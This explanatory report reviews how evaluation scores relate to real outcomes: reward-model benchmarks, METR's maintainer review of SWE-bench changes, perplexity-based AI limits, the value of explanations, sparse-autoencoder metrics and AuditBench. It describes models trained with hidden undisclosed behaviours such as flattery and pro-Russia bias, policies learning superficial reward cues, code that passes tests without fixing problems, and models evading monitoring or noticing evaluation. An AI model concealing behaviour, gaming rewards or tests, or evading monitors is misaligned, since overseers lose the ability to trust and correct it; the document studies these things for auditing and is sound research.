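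A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers from many chatbots. During policy training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers, meaning those the current policy generates, and these change as the policy learns. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the fixed set but much less accurate on the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, so two reward models with the same accuracy can have different biases.

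The same Llama-based reward models did very well at another job, best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training of the chatbot. With 16 answers from the same early version of Tulu, the three Llama-based models gave the best results of all 17 reward models. Across a larger set of 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. A developer who wants to filter a chatbot's answers can therefore put some trust in the benchmark, but one who wants to train a chatbot should first check where the reward model came from. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model family.

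Switching benchmarks would not have avoided the problem. The 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with their scores on four other benchmarks, and the Llama-based models ranked near the top on all of them.

### Accurate rewards with too little spread

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this mathematically. In their simplest case, the policy has an adjustable score for each possible answer, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. At the start of training, the score for answer y changes at the rate

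p(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

Here p(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, the term in brackets is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Pairwise accuracy | Initial push towards A |
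|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.003 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 67% | 0.211 |

The second reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order, but it pushes the policy towards the best answer 63 times as strongly.

Multiplying all of the first model's rewards by 50 would fix this example, and developers usually put reward models on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model gives widely different rewards to answers the policy never writes and nearly equal rewards to the answers it does write. Two policies can therefore learn at different speeds from the same reward model.

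Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, V, the average squared difference between the reward for one of the policy's answers and the policy's average reward. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second proof covers only the simple policy above and assumes exact calculations that real training has to approximate, but experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

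A wide spread is no substitute for accuracy, because a reward model that strongly favours bad answers will quickly train a bad policy.

Low variance in the rewards may explain the results with the Llama-based reward models. Choosing the best of 16 answers uses only their order, so a small spread does no harm. In training, a small spread would leave the policy close to where it started, which is roughly what Malik and colleagues saw. But a reward model that became less accurate as the policy's answers changed could produce the same pattern, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

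### Right for the wrong reason

Some newer reward models write a short explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A reward model may pick the sympathetic one because it has bullet points. The choice is correct, but a policy trained on such choices can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

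Lai and colleagues compared two of these reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The models picked the answer people preferred in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs, respectively. Reward rose steadily during training with both models, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

The explanations had already revealed a difference. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model's explanation matched it. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation failed to match 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers combine the choice and the explanation in one number:

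fidelity score = share of pairs with both the right choice and a matching explanation

For RRM-32B this is 74.7% × 0.41, or about 31%, and for Qwen3-14B it is 44%.

On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score correlated at 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.366. This is much better evidence that a benchmark can predict training results, but it seems to rest on only seven reward models. Six appear in the paper's table of training results, and the seventh is RRM-32B. The table below also gives the correlations for the six alone, recalculated from the published averages.

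| Preference data | Accuracy, all | Fidelity score, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better on all three datasets, but its advantage shrinks, and on HelpSteer3 it almost disappears. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Two of the six were also trained to make their explanations match reference ones, so the comparison also partly tests that training method.

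Both studies' final result is itself an average of benchmark scores. The best reward model from Lai and colleagues raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 61.7. All the gain came from three tests of conversation and general ability, while scores for mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions fell slightly. A developer building a coding assistant would therefore have reason to prefer a different reward model. Neither study measured whether people made better decisions with the trained chatbots.

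### Code that passes tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to fix it. An automatic grader then runs a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a change, that is, to add it to the project's code, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the model can resolve 60% of such problems.

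METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. These changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know which changes came from AI.

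METR used the human-written changes to correct for inconsistent reviewing. Maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though every one had once been good enough to merge. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below test scores with this correction and about 35 points below without it.

To see what the correction assumes, suppose maintainers accept a share a of the good changes and a share b of the bad ones. If a share q of a model's changes are good, the merge rate is

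m = qa + (1 − q)b

which gives

q = (m − b) / (a − b)

METR's division is this formula with a = 0.68 and b = 0. If maintainers also let through 10% of the bad changes, a merge rate of 34% implies that only 41% were good, so the correction may overstate how many of the models' changes were good. It may also understate it, because some maintainers could have recognised the human-written changes and accepted them more readily. The 68% was estimated from 47 changes, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Over that range, the average gap would still be substantial, at roughly 18 to 30 points.

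The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. How much the gap matters therefore depends on the user. Someone who needs a quick fix for a private script may not care about style, while a maintainer has to work with the code for years, but both need the change to fix the problem.

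METR also showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, who found an acceptable change for only one problem. Failing the tests is therefore strong evidence that a change is bad, and a much more reliable signal than passing them.

Test scores can also exaggerate the difference between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but their merge rates were almost the same. In many of Opus 4's additional passes, the code worked but was of poor quality. Over the whole period, corrected merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when the analysis included only the leading model at each time.

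METR cautions that the study doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises the code after the maintainer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. A study that let models respond to comments could measure how much time a maintainer spends before a change is ready, which is closer to what maintainers want to know. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24 points do not describe current models.

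### Perplexity as a yardstick

Before any training on rewards, a language model learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. It gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the cross-entropy from the MRI studies, with the token that really came next as the correct answer. The perplexity follows from it:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, its average loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. That perplexity matches the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits.

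In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this number to pace AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress a huge amount of data. Tracking compression should therefore show how quickly AI is advancing, whatever methods developers use and however much of the work AI does itself.

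Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which the company measures on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from Pachocki's forecast. The second column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or capability |
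|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects but can't specify |

The proposal, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), has two parts. Developers would agree on how to evaluate models that reach the next range. They would also commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits of this kind, with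 safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. One person quoted there says it is much better than counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. The loss would reflect those gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

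Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 210. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.84 and 0.70, and the second model appears to have reached the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. The companies would still need to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training.

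### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant, and the loss doesn't reflect this stage.

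The table shows how much this can matter. The capability scores combine many abilities and come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

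A limit on prediction loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining than GPT-4o, scored only 10 points higher than it.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily get round a limit. A developer normally wants a low loss, but under a limit it would want the figure to look high. It could change the training method, at almost no cost, to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

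Even an honest company would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, since the limit wouldn't cover it. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage for alignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could then slow the training it measures while encouraging the stage more likely to produce misbehaviour.

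Pachocki partly anticipates these objections by referring to "other measurements" besides perplexity in the proposal. The disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on the loss. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mostly from better compression. If so, the loss would give an early warning even though it misses some later gains. OpenAI's figures fit this view, but they are a few points from one company, matched with capabilities after the fact. They don't show which capability will appear at 0.70, which people setting a safety limit need to anticipate. Prediction error does bound the loss from decisions based on the predictions, but a limit on AI development also concerns what a model can do after further training.

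Besides the loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent, but they may be harder to measure reliably, because Pachocki expects models with lower perplexity to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. The pretraining loss is less affected because it comes from simple text prediction, before the model has learned to act as an assistant.

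## Explanations and the decisions they improve

Developers often give users an explanation along with an AI system's output. A program that flags fake hotel reviews might highlight the words that most affected its verdict, or show a similar review from its training data. Researchers usually judge explanations by how faithfully they reflect the model's workings, how little they change when the input changes slightly, or how well users say they understand the model. When an explanation is supposed to help someone make a decision, these measures are all proxies for how much it helps. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision.

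### The value of information

In Guo and colleagues' notation for a decision problem, a is an action, s is a state of the world, p(s) is that state's prior probability, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in state s. The signal v is whatever the person sees before choosing, and p(v, s) is the probability of each combination of signal and state.

A perfectly rational agent knows all these probabilities, updates its beliefs after seeing the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average utility is the rational benchmark:

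R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

Without the signal, the agent has to treat every case alike, which gives the baseline:

R₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

The value of information is R(V) − R₀. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), an earlier paper that applied the same calculation to charts, calls this difference the room for improvement on the task.

Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and ε for no biopsy. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy's expected utility is p, so the doctor should order one when p > ε. This is the farmers' cost-loss rule with ε in place of C/L.

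Suppose half the patients have the disease, a blood test is right 75% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and ε is 0.5. Without the test, the expected utility is 0.5 whatever the doctor does. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 0.75, so a biopsy has an expected utility of 0.75. After a negative result, the chance of disease is 0.25, so the doctor does better to skip the biopsy and get 0.5. Each result occurs half the time, so the benchmark is 0.625, which is 0.125 higher than the expected utility without the test.

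Guo and colleagues estimated the same quantity from hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart disease. With ε at 0.5, the patient data were worth about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, which made them about as useful for this decision as the invented blood test. The researchers chose this ε only for demonstration. It treats a missed disease as exactly as bad as a needless biopsy, which few doctors would accept.

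### Garbled signals and Blackwell's theorem

Suppose the doctor can run the blood test twice, with independent errors. Two positive results raise the chance of disease to 0.9, two negative results lower it to 0.1, and one of each leaves it at 0.5. The table gives the expected utility for three values of ε.

| Utility of no biopsy (ε) | No test | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
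| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.831 |

At 0.5, the second test adds nothing, because a conflicting result only makes the doctor indifferent. At 0.2 and 0.8, it takes two agreeing results to change the decision. The value of each test depends on the decision, but two tests are never worse than one.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, uses this pair of signals to introduce garbling. Signal A is a garbling of signal B if someone who sees only B could produce A by a fixed rule, possibly with randomness. Here the rule is to ignore the second test result. In matrix form, **P** = **QM**, where the rows of **P** and **Q** give the probabilities of the results of A and B, respectively, in each state, and **M** gives the probability of turning each result of B into each result of A. For a sick patient, the chance that the first of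 two tests is positive is 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4, the same as for a single test.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that garbling is the only reason one signal can be at least as good as another for every decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as three equivalent conditions on signals A and B:

1. B is a garbling of A.
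2. Any way of acting that is possible with B is also possible with A.
3. Every rational agent does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the prior probabilities and utilities.

Condition 1 implies 2 because someone with A can imitate B and act on the imitation. Condition 2 implies 3 because extra options can't hurt a rational agent. To show that 3 implies 2, suppose B allowed some pattern of behaviour that A did not. Then an agent whose utilities rewarded this pattern above anything possible with A would prefer B, contradicting 3. To show that 2 implies 1, let the action be to announce B's result. If someone with A can do this equally well in every state, B is a garbling of A.

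Most pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose test A never gives a false alarm but misses half the sick patients, while test B catches every sick patient but gives a false alarm for half the healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, A is better when ε is 0.8 (0.85 against 0.80) and B is better when ε is 0.2 (0.55 against 0.50). Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two states, the ranking depends only on the two kinds of error. The ROC curves of these two tests cross, so the result agrees with the earlier rule for ROC curves.

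### Why explanations add nothing for a rational agent

Let x be the features of a case, such as the text of a review, ŷ the model's prediction and z the explanation. A program computes z from x and ŷ. Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to prove that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The proof has two steps:

1. An agent with x, ŷ and z can ignore z, so it does at least as well as an agent with only x and ŷ.
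2. An agent with only x and ŷ can compute z and then do whatever the other agent would do, so it does at least as well too.

Each agent does at least as well as the other, so they do equally well. By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing if the agent has all the model's inputs. The result is related to the data-processing inequality, which limits how much denoising can help an ideal observer.

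Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that the recipient falls short of the rational agent. Guo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Some people miss some of the information in the features, and highlighting may help them find the important words. Others form the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to accept the prediction. People who know nothing about how the features or predictions relate to the truth can't use such hints and need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

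The proof also assumes that the agent has the same inputs as the model. If the model has an X-ray that the nurse hasn't seen, its prediction and explanation can give the nurse new information.

### Three measures of an explanation

The framework compares what people could gain from the information with what they actually gain. In the table, H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

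| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R₀ | The most anyone could gain from the features of each case |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | The part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already contain |
| Behavioural value | People's average utility with the explanation, minus without it | The uplift from the explanation |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because no explanation can add to what a rational agent learns from the features. If this value is small, there is little point in testing any explanation for that decision. To compare explanations, an evaluator can calculate R(Z) − R₀, the gain for a rational agent who sees only the explanation. In the biopsy example, similar past cases gave a larger gain than highlighting, but all four explanations tested gave a far smaller gain than the full patient data.

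To calculate R(H), Guo and colleagues give people's decisions to the rational agent as a signal. A doctor who was wrong every time would get a perfect R(H), because the agent could reverse each decision. R(H) therefore measures the information in people's decisions, which may be much better than the decisions themselves. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the idea to several decision-makers, including AI models, and to the value of a signal in a single case.

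### Fake reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people hired online to spot fake reviews of Chicago hotels. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time. People were right 51.1% of the time on their own, no better than chance, and 61.9% when they saw the classifier's prediction. Other groups saw the prediction with one of three additions: highlights on the ten words the classifier weighted most heavily, two similar reviews, or highlights on words chosen at random. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

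In the other experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) had people decide whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was about as accurate as people. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted phrases supporting the recommendation, phrases supporting both answers, a mixture that depended on the AI's confidence, or phrases chosen by an expert.

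The table shows how much each explanation changed accuracy in the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Highlighted words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake reviews | Random highlights | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | All within −0.01 to 0.02 |
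| Sentiment, beers | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | All within −0.03 to 0.01 |

Random highlights give no clue about whether a review is fake, yet they produced about 70% of the gain from the real ones. They seem to have worked by making people follow the classifier more often. People agreed with it on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. If people follow a share t of the verdicts, without any sense of which are right, their accuracy is

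0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

For the real highlights, this gives an accuracy of 71.2%, close to the 72.5% that people achieved. Nearly all of their performance therefore fits with their trusting a good classifier more, rather than learning to recognise its mistakes. The difference in agreement between real and random highlights would by itself raise accuracy by 3.9 points, more than the measured difference of about 3 points.

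Another result from Lai and Tan supports this interpretation. Telling people that the classifier was right only 50% of the time also made them significantly more accurate than showing the verdict alone. They followed the verdict more often, though a rational person would ignore one no better than a coin toss, and they benefited because the classifier's true accuracy was 87%.

An evaluator who measures only average accuracy could therefore credit an explanation for a gain that any uninformative addition would have produced. Comparing the explanation with a placebo, such as random highlighting, can reveal this. It also helps to report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong, because extra trust does harm there. In the beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the recommendation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall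 accuracy barely changed. With book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easier to see.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to what people already knew. People were poor at spotting fakes, so an explanation could add a lot. They were good at judging sentiment, and most of the explanations contained almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted the failure. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after they knew the results. The framework also doesn't account for the random highlights, because it measures the information people could use, and the highlights changed how much people relied on the classifier.

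### What other experiments found

Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and many experiments supplied several. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their typical spread.

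On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence against an effect of explanations than it seems, because the comparison is mostly between different experiments with different tasks, and their results varied enormously. Explanations could help in some settings and harm in others without changing the average.

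The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. Together they did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The second case includes the fake reviews, where people shown real highlights were right 72.5% of the time but would have been right 87% of the time if they had always accepted the classifier's answer.

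People may also need practice to benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and checked whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

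Feedback is a sensible remedy because people can use it to learn when an explanation accompanies a mistake, but it isn't always enough. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every review. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better (89%) than people alone (82%) or the AI alone (84%), but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

Some explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which domain experts did real manufacturing work with AI advice. Explaining the advice with heatmaps cut their median error rate to a fifth of the rate with the same kind of advice and no explanation.

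### The data the framework needs

An evaluator can use the framework only with cases whose true state is known, and also has to choose a utility function. Guo and colleagues suggest that when users weigh errors differently, the evaluator can calculate the value of information at every threshold for acting and take the lowest. But over the full range from 0 to 1, the lowest value is always zero, because information never changes the decision of someone who would act at any probability. The evaluator therefore has to limit the range to thresholds that real users have, as with net benefit curves.

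Text and images cause a further problem because each example is unique. An agent that had seen every review with its label would know every answer. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and estimate the chance of each state within a group, which they call coarsening. They accept a grouping only if the agent does about as well on held-out cases as on those used for the estimate.

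The resulting benchmark may still be too high. In the fake-review task, people's decisions without explanations scored about 0.1 above the baseline, a gain that Guo and colleagues put at about a fifth of the theoretic value. These rounded figures imply a theoretic value of about 0.5. Guessing already scores 0.5, so the rational agent would be right almost every time, far more often than the classifier. Overfitting could explain some of that difference.

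Coarsening also weakens the comparison with people. Guo and colleagues point out that participants should see the coarsened cases, since the full text may contain information that the benchmark leaves out. Participants in both earlier experiments saw the full text, so the rational benchmark is not a strict upper limit on their performance, and the uplift as a share of the theoretic value is only a rough guide. It is also unclear how to show a person a group of reviews instead of a single one.

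### A small audit of a language model

The last demonstration by Guo and colleagues concerns explanations of a model's internal activity. They trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless ones. An auditor saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. The auditor saw plain-language descriptions of the one to five most important features. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and acted as the auditor.

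| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

The researchers estimate that three features already gave a rational agent about 96% of the available value. The stand-in auditor used little of that value but kept improving as it received more features. Human auditors might do better or worse. Also, only the instructions for the version with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst. This could have affected the comparison with no features, but not the improvement from one feature to five, since those versions shared the same instructions.

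The proof that explanations add nothing doesn't cover this kind of audit. It applies when the agent could compute the explanation from the input and output, which requires knowing the model. The auditor is still trying to find out which model they are auditing, and two models can write the same sentence with different internal activity. Internal features can therefore give even a perfectly rational auditor new information. Larger audit experiments test whether real auditors can use it.

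## Interpretability tools in audits for hidden behaviour

Auditors usually want to know whether a model does anything that its developers didn't intend and that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as favouring one country in policy discussions. This is harder to determine than which of two models wrote a text. Auditors can chat with the model or use interpretability tools, which read or alter its activations (the numbers it computes internally). Tool developers have mostly relied on scores that don't involve an auditor, but several studies from 2026 measure whether the tools help auditors reach the right answer.

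### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of the most popular of these tools. An activation is a long list of numbers, **x**, few of which mean anything on their own. An SAE converts it into a longer list of features, **h**, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

**h** = ReLU(**W**₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = **W**₂**h** + **b**₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the SAE learns the values in **W** and **b** during training. Training minimises

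‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of **h**)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second favours sparsity, so that a person has only a few active features to read. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The usual scores measure these same two properties. Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of active features. Researchers measure reconstruction by the squared error or by the loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when **x̂** takes the place of **x**:

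loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the loss recovered is 7.2/7.5, or 96%.

Good scores on both reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with one feature active at a time but explain nothing. A subtler problem is absorption. A feature for "starts with S" may be active on 95% of such words and silent on an arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on those words instead. This improves sparsity but misleads anyone who relies on the feature.

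Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, using a benchmark they built with eight metrics. The metrics cover how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how well a single feature identifies a known concept, and whether someone can change one concept without disturbing others. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than two other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better, but in most designs they separated concepts less well.

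### Testing the benchmark

Two of the five metrics on which the Matryoshka design did best are unreliable. Both involve switching off the features most closely linked to a concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether this removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether it damages the classifier for that concept without affecting the classifiers for other concepts.

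In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) five times with different random seeds. With 50 features switched off, its average score on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguished by a single run of each. With 500 switched off, scores on both TPP and spurious correlation removal (SCR) fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

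Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known features to calculate each SAE's true quality. Across 35 trained SAEs, TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35. With 500 features switched off, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

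The most reliable metric was a version of the concept-identification test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It still separated similar SAEs poorly, and no metric separated them as clearly as squared reconstruction error. Developers can therefore measure reconstruction precisely, but the scores closer to actual use are noisy. The finding that reconstruction doesn't identify the best design still has some support, because the Matryoshka design also led on three metrics other than SCR and TPP. However, none of the eight metrics involves an auditor making a decision.

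### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) included the auditor in the evaluation. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. One model flatters users, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

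The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that the target had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, each with 16 runs per target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

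| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these techniques without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

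In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. For user messages, it writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. The automated versions use another model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. Honesty steering changes the target's activations in a direction meant to make the target more honest, and shows the investigator the normal and altered answers together.

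The three best tools don't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made little difference on average, although they helped in particular cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, chat with SAEs in 8, and automated text completion in 15.

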